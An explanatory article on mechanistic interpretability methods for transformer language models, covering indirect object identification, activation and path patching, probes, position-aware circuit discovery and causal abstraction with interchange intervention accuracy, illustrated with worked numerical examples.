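# Localising and specifying the internal components of language models with synthetic tasks

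## What does it mean to localise and to specify a component?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine and alter the internal values of a network, usually a transformer language model, to see what changes. Localisation means finding which parts of the network a behaviour depends on, at which layers and at which positions in the prompt. Specification means stating such a part's inputs and outputs precisely enough to predict what happens when researchers intervene on it. A component is any part of the computation that researchers can intervene on. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), uses the word in a similar way.

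Much of this work relies on synthetic tasks, which are families of artificial prompts. A researcher writes a template with fixed wording and fills its slots with names, places or objects. Two prompts from the same template can differ in a single word, which is hard to arrange with ordinary text. Any difference between the network's internal values on the two prompts must then come from that word.

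### The transformer as a grid

A decoder transformer predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then updates all the vectors layer by layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, picture the process as a grid, with the token positions along one side and the layers along the other. Each cell of the grid holds one vector, the state at that position after that layer. The update from one layer to the next is a sum:

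$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token position and $l$ is the layer. The state vector $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the layer's input, and $h_i^{(l)}$ is its output. The output of the layer's attention is $a_i^{(l)}$, and the output of its MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) is $m_i^{(l)}$. The starting state $h_i^{(0)}$ is a vector for the token plus a vector for its position.

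Attention is the only term that moves information between positions. The model computes $a_i^{(l)}$ from the previous layer's states at positions 1 to $i$, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The MLP block at position $i$ takes input only from position $i$. In GPT-2, this input is the rescaled sum $h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$, which includes the attention output of the same layer. Some later designs compute attention and MLP in parallel instead. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

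An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and $a_i^{(l)}$ is the sum of their outputs. GPT-2 small, which many of the studies below use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers refer to a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

Each layer only adds to the state, so the vector at a position, called the residual stream, is a running total of everything that earlier components have put there. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel that each head and MLP block reads from and adds its output to. An early head can therefore directly affect a component many layers later, and researchers call such a connection an edge.

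### Sizes of component

A researcher who wants to localise a behaviour has to decide how finely to divide the grid. The common choices, from coarse to fine, are:

- The whole residual stream at one layer and one token position. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, worked at this size, which kept the number of experiments manageable across 18 models.
- The output of an attention layer or an MLP block at one position. Meng and colleagues compared the two in GPT-2 XL by restoring them in runs where noise had obscured the subject of a factual sentence. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, and restoring attention outputs by 1.6.
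- The output of a single attention head.
- A single neuron inside an MLP block.
- A subspace, meaning one or more directions within an activation vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) compares interventions on one-dimensional subspaces with interventions on full components. Features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few learned features, are a related choice.

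The number of components grows quickly along this list. The models that Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. Coarse components take little compute to test but are hard to interpret. For example, the state at the last position in layer 20 contains whatever the first 20 layers wrote there, so an experiment on it can show that some information has arrived by that point, but not which head brought it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components.

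### Indirect object identification

The standard synthetic task is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice, while Mary, the indirect object, occurs once. Both names are plausible English continuations, and the only clue to the right one is which name the second clause repeats.

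Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and used only single-token names. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists practical reasons why the task remains in use: the one-token answer is easy to score, the template varies along controlled dimensions, and there is an existing literature to compare against.

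### One interchange intervention, step by step

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, the most common form of activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a base input, which is the prompt under study, and on a source input, then replaces an activation in the base run with the corresponding activation from the source run. Suppose the base is the sentence above, with the answer "Mary", and the source is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", with the answer "John". Let the component be one attention head at the last token, "to".

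1. Run the model on the source input and store the head's output at "to".
2. Run the model on the base input without any change and record the logits.
3. Run the model on the base input again. When the computation reaches the chosen head at "to", discard its output and insert the stored one. Let all later components compute as usual from the altered state.
4. Compare the logits of this patched run with those of the two ordinary runs.

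The researcher then repeats the last two steps for every other head, layer or position of interest. If a patch pushes the answer towards "John", the stored vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and later parts of the network used it.

The experiment cannot detect components that handle only what the prompts share, such as the language, the store and the apple. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". With a source about the Louvre, the experiment locates where the model handles the landmark, while with an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, it locates where the model represents the language. The choice of source also matters within IOI. The source above changes both the answer's name and its position in the sentence, since John comes second. A source beginning "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave" changes the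 name but keeps the answer in first position.

Older methods often use zero ablation, which sets an activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average of what they receive. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. An interchange intervention instead inserts a value that the component produces on some valid prompt, though the combination of that value with the rest of the base run may never occur in practice.

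To measure the effect, most IOI studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. With invented numbers, the three runs might look like this:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference (Mary − John) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Source | 11.8 | 14.8 | −3.0 |
| Patched | 14.1 | 13.5 | 0.6 |

A logit difference of $d$ means that the first name is $e^d$ times as probable as the second. In the base run "Mary" is therefore about 20 times as probable as "John", and in the patched run about 1.8 times. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the effect so that 0 stands for no change and 1 for a complete switch to the source run's behaviour:

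$$\frac{0.6 - 3.0}{-3.0 - 3.0} = 0.4$$

The head accounts for 40% of the distance between the two runs. A measure that only checked which name was more probable would have recorded no change, because "Mary" is still more probable. For comparison, Wang and colleagues measured a real average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on unaltered IOI prompts.

The logit difference also isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged. It suits the additive residual stream because each component contributes a roughly fixed amount to it. Probabilities lack this property. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that simply damages the network tends to shrink the logit difference, and a fall from 3.0 towards zero then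 looks like movement towards the source. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. In the invented example, "Mary" lost 0.9 and "John" gained 1.5, which is more than indiscriminate damage would probably produce.

### Why a probe does not show use

An easier way to look for information in an activation is to train a probe, a classifier that takes the activation as input and predicts some property of the prompt. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, $g$ turns scores into a prediction and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted property. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, the activation contains the property in an accessible form.

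A probe can show that an activation correlates with a property, but not whether any later component depends on that information. For example, a probe might recover the word "store" from the state at the end of an IOI prompt, yet removing that information could leave the model's choice between Mary and John unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

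*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an example of this gap. In one test condition, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream identified the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model answered incorrectly, 37 times the accuracy of guessing. The answer was present in the state, but the probe result does not show whether the model failed to use it or used it and gave more weight to something else.

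In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an earlier language model, uses the properties that probes can read from its internal representations. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from the representations and measured how much BERT's word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much its removal hurt the predictions. Removal is difficult because it has to erase all of the target property and leave unrelated information alone, a requirement that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) attributes to later work. Probes are still useful for suggesting where to look, but a claim that the model uses what a probe finds needs an intervention.

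### The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used interventions on attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small solves IOI. They claimed that the model in effect finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the last token, where they reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

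The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and edges that supposedly accounts for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced this one by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant of the intervention restricted to chosen connections.

They then replaced all other heads with their average outputs. The remaining circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it reproduced about 87% of the behaviour. This agreement is called faithfulness. The circuit did less well on a harder test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares their behaviour. When a search picked sets of heads to make the mismatch as large as possible, the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues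 found some of them when they disabled all three name mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They included eight of these backups in the circuit. They did not intervene on the MLP blocks, so their account covers only attention heads.

### A head with a known location and an unknown function

Two heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, show how localisation can succeed without specification. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of either head, the logit difference went up, so both heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. The heads attended to names and lowered those names' logits. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model to "hedge" and so avoid large errors when it is wrong.

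By then the heads' location and the direction of their effect on this task were well established, but the 2022 results gave no general account of what activates the heads. A reader could not have predicted from them what head 10.7 would do with a sentence with no names.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing description for head 10.7. When earlier components favour a next token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components of GPT-2 small favour repeating "love". The head attends to "love" and suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI sentence, the name movers favour "Mary", and the head lowers its logit because "Mary" already occurs in the text.

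McDougall and colleagues checked the description in the head's weights and on ordinary web text. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. They then removed everything the head does except the behaviour they had described, and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. They compared this shift with the one caused by replacing the head's entire direct effect with its average. By this measure, the description accounts for 76.9% of what the head does. It does not specify exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

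The description also helps predict the effects of interventions, which the location alone could not do. If a researcher disables the name movers, the model favours "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress and its negative contribution should shrink. McDougall and colleagues found this effect in both negative heads, and it accounted for 39% of the compensation that follows when the name movers are disabled.

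## What are a component's inputs and outputs at a token position?

In the copy suppression account of head 10.7, the input is the token that earlier components predict, and the output is a lower logit for that token. Inputs and outputs are hard to specify at a single position because attention brings in information from other positions. What counts as an input also depends on whether the component is a whole residual state, an attention head or a single edge.

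### The residual stream at the last position

Variengien and Winsor patched the whole residual state at the last token. They write the output of the patched run as

$$M\big(x_2 \mid z_n^L \leftarrow z_n^L(x_1)\big)$$

where $x_2$ is the base input, $x_1$ is the source input, $n$ is the last position and $z_n^L$ is the residual stream there at layer $L$. In one of their examples, the base is a story about Bob in Paris, followed by a question about the character's name. The source is a story about Alice in London, followed by a question about the city.

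The patch discards everything that the layers up to $L$ computed at the last position of the base. It changes nothing at earlier positions, in any layer, because a token cannot draw on later tokens. The later layers at the last position therefore work with a mixture. Their first queries come from the source state, but the keys and values at all earlier positions come from Bob's story and the question about his name. The rest of the computation is in effect a function with two inputs:

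$$\text{logits} = F_{>L}\big(z_n^L(x_1),\; Z_{<n}(x_2)\big)$$

Here $Z_{<n}$ stands for the states at all earlier positions from layer $L$ onwards. The model's answer indicates what the patched state contributed:

- "Bob" means that the patch made no difference. The state did not yet contain anything about the source's question or story that later layers used.
- "London" means that the state already contained the source's answer.
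- "Paris" means that the state determined which question the model answered, while the earlier positions supplied the story. Neither ordinary run would give this answer.

Variengien and Winsor obtained the "Paris" type of answer by patching middle layers. A patch at an earlier position would be harder to interpret, because the change could spread through attention to every later position.

In a forum post about the study, Alexandre Variengien describes the layer where this effect is strongest as an interface. By that layer, information about the question has reached the last position, and the model searches the story afterwards. He warns that this may not be the layer where the model works out what the question means, because the experiments covered only the last position. The model may have processed the question over several layers at the question's own tokens, then copied the result to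 the last position through attention.

The results for the language model Pythia-2.8b make this plausible. The patch's success rate jumped from 0 to its maximum between layers 14 and 15. Turning a worded question into a usable representation probably takes more than one layer, so the jump looks more like a finished result arriving at the last position. This remains a hypothesis, because patches at that position cannot test it.

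### The inputs of an attention head

An attention head has separate inputs for deciding where to attend and for what it copies. At position $t$ it computes

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j$$

where $h$ is the normalised state that enters the layer and $d$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. The query $q_t$ comes from the receiving position $t$. The keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ come from the positions to which the head can attend, including $t$ itself. Queries and keys together determine the attention pattern, which is the set of weights $a_{tj}$. The values determine what the head moves. The model adds the output $o_t$ to the residual stream at position $t$ and nowhere else.

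An invented example shows why the distinction matters. The base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", with the answer "Mary". The source is "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave an apple to", with the answer "Tom". Suppose a head at the final "to" attends only to the two names in the first clause, and full attention to a name would raise that name's logit by 4.

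In the base run, let the scores $q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ be 1.1 for the first name and 0 for the second. Since $e^{1.1} \approx 3$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The head adds $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ to the logit of "Mary" and $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ to that of "John". In the source run, the answer is the second name, so the weights are swapped.

| Run | Weights on first and second name | Values | Added to the logits |
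|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.75, 0.25 | Mary, John | Mary +3, John +1 |
| Pattern patched | 0.25, 0.75 | Mary, John | Mary +1, John +3 |
| Values patched | 0.75, 0.25 | Anna, Tom | Anna +3, Tom +1 |
| Both patched | 0.25, 0.75 | Anna, Tom | Anna +1, Tom +3 |

Patching the pattern tests whether the head attends to different positions in the two prompts, and patching the values tests whether it would copy different content from the same positions. Patching both replaces the head's whole output, so it cannot separate the two effects. The separate effects also do not add up to the joint effect. The pattern patch changes the head's contribution to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by −4 and the value patch changes it by −2, but patching both changes it by only −2.

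A patch to a single key can also affect several positions. If patching the key at "John" raises its score from 0 to 1.1, both weights become 0.5. The head then adds 2 instead of 3 to "Mary", although nothing at that position has changed.

Each position contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a position with a high weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) ranks connections between positions by the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. In its ablation tests, this ranking worked slightly better than ranking by the weight alone.

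### Queries, keys and values in practice

The circuit for indirect object identification contains an example of each route. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries at the last token, which reduces the name movers' attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend mainly on their own values, which contain the output of earlier heads at the second "John". Keys matter for the induction heads, which detect that "John" has occurred before. Previous token heads store information about "John" at the following token, "went", which changes the induction heads' key there.

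The S-inhibition heads also show why an attention map can mislead. They attend mostly to the second "John", but their output contains the position of the first. Earlier heads put that information into the state at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads copy it from there.

Variengien and Winsor patched attention patterns, but not values, in Pythia-2.8b. Their base prompts asked for the season in which a story was set. They replaced every head's attention pattern over the story with the pattern from a prompt that asked for the character's name in the same story. The model then gave the character's name an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 when they patched the whole residual state from prompts that asked for the name.

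The attention heads themselves contributed about as much to the answer as they did with a natural question about the name, but the MLP blocks contributed 26% less. Variengien and Winsor speculate that late MLP blocks still had access to the original question about the season and worked against the mismatched answer. Patching the whole state would have removed that conflict. They did not test this explanation, but the result suggests that the patched state supplies something that the attention pattern alone does not.

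### Path patching

Replacing a head's output changes the input of every later component at the same position. To test a single edge from component $u$ to component $v$, a researcher changes the output of $u$ only where it enters $v$:

$$h_v^{\text{patched}} = h_v - z_u(\text{base}) + z_u(\text{source})$$

Here $h_v$ is the input of $v$ before normalisation in the base run, and $z_u$ is the output of $u$. All other components still receive the base value of $z_u$ directly, and everything that depends on $v$ is then recomputed. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, path patching, for connections between attention heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths from the input to the output.

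They explain the method with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. If the input has a separate copy for each path, the whole network is

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In an ordinary run all four copies are equal. To patch one path, the researcher gives the source input to one copy and the base input to the rest. Take, for illustration, $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 0:

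- With the base input everywhere, the output is $9 + 2 + 1 = 12$.
- With the source in $x_3$, which patches the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, the output is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$.
- With the source in $x_1$, which patches the path from $f_0$ straight to the output, it is $9 + 0 + 1 = 10$.
- With the source in both, it is $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$.

Layer $f_0$ has a total effect of 10, of which 8 goes through $f_1$ and 2 is direct. An ordinary patch of $f_0$ would show only the total.

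Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the method to test claims about which paths matter. They leave the supposedly important paths on the base input and give the source input to all the others. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. Their score compares the average change in the output with the change when every path receives the source:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x), G_H(x, x'))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x), G(x'))]}$$

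Here $x$ is the base input, $x'$ is the source input, $G_H$ is the network with the supposedly unimportant paths patched, and $\delta$ measures how much two outputs differ.

They applied this to induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan". According to the standard explanation, a head in the first layer records at "athan" that the preceding token was "N". At the later "N", an induction head forms a query from "N", matches it with the key at "athan" and copies the value from that position.

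This explanation includes a separate claim about each input, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims on ordinary web text. They then allowed additional paths from the relevant token through any first-layer head. For the key, they also removed paths from tokens further back.

| Input of the induction heads | Standard explanation | With the revised paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
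| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

On this scale, an explanation that scores 0% is only as accurate as the claim that the induction heads have no effect. The standard explanation therefore described the heads poorly on web text, even though the mechanism it describes is real. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%.

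The remaining errors suggested that, besides continuing repeated sequences, head 1.5 raises the probability of some earlier tokens regardless of what came before them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this "parroting". Adding the paths for parroting raised the score to 73.5%.

A high score does not show that a list of paths is complete. Suppose a majority vote over several identical heads determines an output. Any set containing most of these heads would explain the behaviour perfectly, even though the remaining heads also contribute to the vote. The score also does not show what the paths compute.

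The choice of source input can help narrow down which information a component uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that [N]-", where [N] is a number. When they added noise to the number that head 5.6 received, the probability of a number as the next word fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they used a different number instead, the probability was 88.0%. This fits their guess that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, without conveying which one.

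### Direct effect

Path patching to the logits measures a component's direct effect, meaning the effect that does not pass through other components. Variengien and Winsor measured it for questions about a story. For a prompt $x$ with context $C$ (the story) and request $R$ (the question), they first define how strongly the model prefers a target token $t$:

$$\text{Metric}(x, t) = \mathbb{E}_{(R', C') \sim T,\; R' \neq R}\big[\pi_t(x) - \pi_{R'(C)}(x)\big]$$

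The symbol $\pi$ stands for the logits and $T$ for the task's set of prompts. $R'(C)$ is the correct answer to a different question about the same story. If the question asks for the city, the metric compares the logit of the city with those of the character's name, the occupation and so on. The direct effect of a component $c$ is the average drop in this metric after a patch on the path from $c$ to the logits:

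$$\text{DE}(c, x, t) = \text{Metric}(x, t) - \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{cor}} \sim T,\; R_{\text{cor}} \neq R}\Big[\text{Metric}\big(x, t \mid [c \to \pi] \leftarrow [c \to \pi](x_{\text{cor}})\big)\Big]$$

The source input $x_{\text{cor}}$ is a prompt from the same task with a different question. To compare effects across prompts, Variengien and Winsor divide the direct effect by the total effect, which is the drop in the metric when they replace the logits with those from $x_{\text{cor}}$. For example, if the metric is 5.0 in the base run, 4.5 after patching one head's path and 0 after replacing the logits, the direct effect is 0.5 and the total effect is 5.0, so the head accounts for 10% of the total.

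Whether an effect is direct depends on how researchers divide the network into components. Variengien and Winsor treat MLP blocks as components, so a direct path cannot pass through one. Wang and colleagues allow MLP blocks on a direct path and exclude only other attention heads. A head that affects the answer only through a later MLP block would therefore have a direct effect by Wang and colleagues' definition but not by Variengien and Winsor's.

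A component can also be essential without a large direct effect. The S-inhibition heads, for example, affect the answer by changing the name movers' queries.

### What goes wrong when positions are ignored

Wang and colleagues located each head in their circuit at particular positions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the same circuit as a reference. It keeps the previous token heads only at the token after the first "John", the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", and the rest only at the last token. Wang and colleagues calculate that the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads, so keeping them active at every position would include far more computation than the explanation covers.

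Automatic methods for finding circuits usually include each edge at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting errors. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, so an edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a sum of 0, as if it did nothing. Small scores can also add up, so that an edge that scores 1 at each of 12 positions outranks an edge that scores 10 at a single position.

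Haklay and colleagues tested how much cancellation across positions and the accumulation of small scores affect the ranking of GPT-2 small's edges on indirect object identification. Rankings with and without cancellation differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on a different sample of prompts. Ranking edges by their sum over positions instead of their largest score at any one position made a difference of 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

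### Edges between positions

The method of Haklay and colleagues, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives each edge a separate score at each position. It builds on an approximation for ordinary edges, because patching every edge in turn would take too long:

$$M(x \mid e = e_{x'}) - M(x) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $M$ is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, and $e$ is the edge from $u$ to $v$. The vectors $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ in the base and source runs. The gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ measures how sensitive $M$ is to small changes in the input of $v$. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, this kind of approximation takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

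The formula above covers only components at the same position. To include connections across positions, Haklay and colleagues define three edges between a head's output at position $t$ and each position $t'$ up to and including $t$:

1. The value edge replaces the value at $t'$ and leaves the attention pattern unchanged.
2. The key edge replaces the key at $t'$, after which the method recalculates the attention weights.
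3. The query edge uses the source run's query at $t$, but only for the score between $t$ and $t'$.

For each edge, the method computes how the head's output at $t$ would change and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. It then builds a circuit backwards from the logits by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far.

### Aligning prompts of different length

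Scores for individual positions are easy to average only if every prompt has the same words in the same places. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in each prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might have the label "Subject". In another prompt, the two words "Black Plague" would have the same label. Their hand-made schema for indirect object identification divides a prompt like this:

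When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to

The method treats each span as one position. It scores an edge between two spans by adding up the scores of all the corresponding edges between their tokens, then averaging the totals over the prompts. To test the resulting circuit on a particular prompt, it converts each edge between spans back into edges between tokens.

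The spans must be in a fixed order, so prompts that begin "When John and Mary" require a separate schema. A single schema could cover both orders only by putting the two names in the same span, which would mix the signals the analysis is meant to separate.

Haklay and colleagues also had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply schemas. In one version, Claude also received a mask that marked the tokens with the most influence on the studied model's output. In the best of three runs for each task and method, 92.4% to 100% of the prompts had a valid division into spans. The labels agreed with a human's for 81.5% to 100% of the spans, depending on the task. In the worst run, only 48.1% of the divisions were valid.

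### Smaller circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: indirect object identification; Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a year with a later one; and Winobias, which tests for gender bias in the interpretation of pronouns. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by how often its most probable token matched the full model's. On Greater-Than, circuits with positions reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits without them, and on the other two tasks they also needed far fewer edges.

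Part of this saving follows from the definitions, because a circuit without positions has to include an edge at every position even if it needs the edge at only one. The circuits are still drawn from very large graphs. With positions included, the graph for GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on an average prompt for indirect object identification, and the graph for Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million.

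The choice of spans affected how faithful the circuits were. On Greater-Than, the schema that Claude wrote without the mask put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits based on Claude's schema were less faithful than those based on the human schema. With the mask, Claude separated the digits the same way as the human schema, and the difference in faithfulness was no longer significant.

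The Winobias results show that a small circuit can also differ systematically from the model. Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama-3-8B gave the biased answer, but some of the smaller circuits often gave the correct one. The biased answer became more common as they added edges to the circuits. They suggest that some components support both answers, but did not analyse these components individually.

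Circuit studies do not yet routinely account for token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still includes or excludes each edge for all positions at once, and leaves position-aware discovery to future work. As a check, it recalculated edge scores separately for each position in five models. Edges shared by two circuits had slightly more similar scores across positions when the circuits came from the same group of inputs than when they came from different groups. The check could not determine how much of the overall difference between groups came from which edges were chosen and how much from the positions where the model uses them.

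## How is a claim about what a component computes stated and tested?

Finding a circuit does not show what each of its components computes. To test a claim about this, researchers write a small algorithm that could solve the task, then check whether interventions on the algorithm and on the network change the answer in the same way. This framework, causal abstraction, comes from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues use it in their benchmark, MIB, which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding a particular variable, such as the carry in an addition.

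### A causal model of addition

The algorithm takes the form of a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. For sums of two-digit numbers, Mueller and colleagues use the method that children learn at school:

$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 + y_1 > 9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad o_1 = (x_1 + y_1) \bmod 10 \qquad o_{10} = x_{10} + y_{10} + c$$

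Here $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the ones digits of the two numbers, $x_{10}$ and $y_{10}$ are their tens digits, and $c$ is the carry. The answer is $o_{10}$ followed by $o_1$.

A network could add correctly without computing a carry, so correct answers alone do not confirm the causal model. The hypothesis is that some part of the network's state plays the same role as $c$. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with the base input "17+25=" and the source input "30+47=":

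1. Align the carry with part of the network. This means choosing a layer, a token position and some features of the state vector there, such as a few directions.
2. Run the causal model on the source. Since 0 + 7 = 7, the carry is 0.
3. Run the causal model on the base, but fix the carry at 0. Its natural value would be 1, because 7 + 5 = 12. The tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the predicted output is 32 instead of 42.
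4. Carry out the matching interchange intervention on the network, replacing only the chosen features.
5. Compare the network's output with the prediction of 32.

The prediction is useful because 32 is the correct answer to neither sum. Other hypotheses about the same features predict other outputs:

| What the replaced features contain | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 42 |
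| The carry | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and count the matches. The resulting score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow \text{Get}(\mathcal{H}(s),\,X)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \text{Get}(\mathcal{N}(s),\,\Pi_X)}(b)\Big]$$

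- $D$ is the set of input pairs and $|D|$ is their number. Each pair consists of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model and $X$ is the variable under test, here the carry.
- $\mathcal{N}$ is the network and $\Pi_X$ is the set of features aligned with $X$.
- $\text{Get}(\mathcal{H}(s), X)$ is the value of $X$ when the causal model runs on the source, and $\text{Get}(\mathcal{N}(s), \Pi_X)$ is the value of the features when the network does.
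- The arrow means that the value on its right replaces the ordinary value. The left side of the equation is therefore the causal model's output for $b$ after the intervention, and the right side is the network's.
- $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

An IIA of 100% means that the causal model predicted the network's output after every intervention tested. The score applies only to the pairs in $D$. Mueller and colleagues also keep only pairs where the network answers both inputs correctly, so their scores describe only how the network reaches correct answers.

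The choice of pairs can determine the outcome of the test. Half of MIB's addition pairs differ in the carry but not in the tens digits of the two numbers, for example 17+75=92 as the base and 11+71=82 as the source. Setting the carry to 0 in the base, copying the tens digit of the source's answer, and copying the source's whole answer all give 82, so these pairs cannot distinguish between the three hypotheses.

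On such pairs, Llama-3.1 8B seemed to represent the carry at the last token in its middle layers. With randomly chosen sources, where the tens digit no longer follows the carry, the alignment failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features probably contained the tens digit of the answer.

### Answer position or answer letter

MIB's synthetic multiple-choice task uses questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options. The causal model first finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. A component that affects the answer could contain either the position or the letter.

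To test whether the patched features contain the position of the correct option or its letter, Mueller and colleagues change both. Suppose the base has options A, B, C and D, with the fourth correct, and the source has options Q, R, S and T, with the second correct. If the patched features contain the position, the network should answer B, the second option of the base. If they contain the letter, it should answer R, even though R does not occur in the base.

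| What changes in the source | Source's answer | Prediction if the features contain the position | Prediction if they contain the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | B | B | B |
| Letters only | T | D | T |
| Both | R | B | R |

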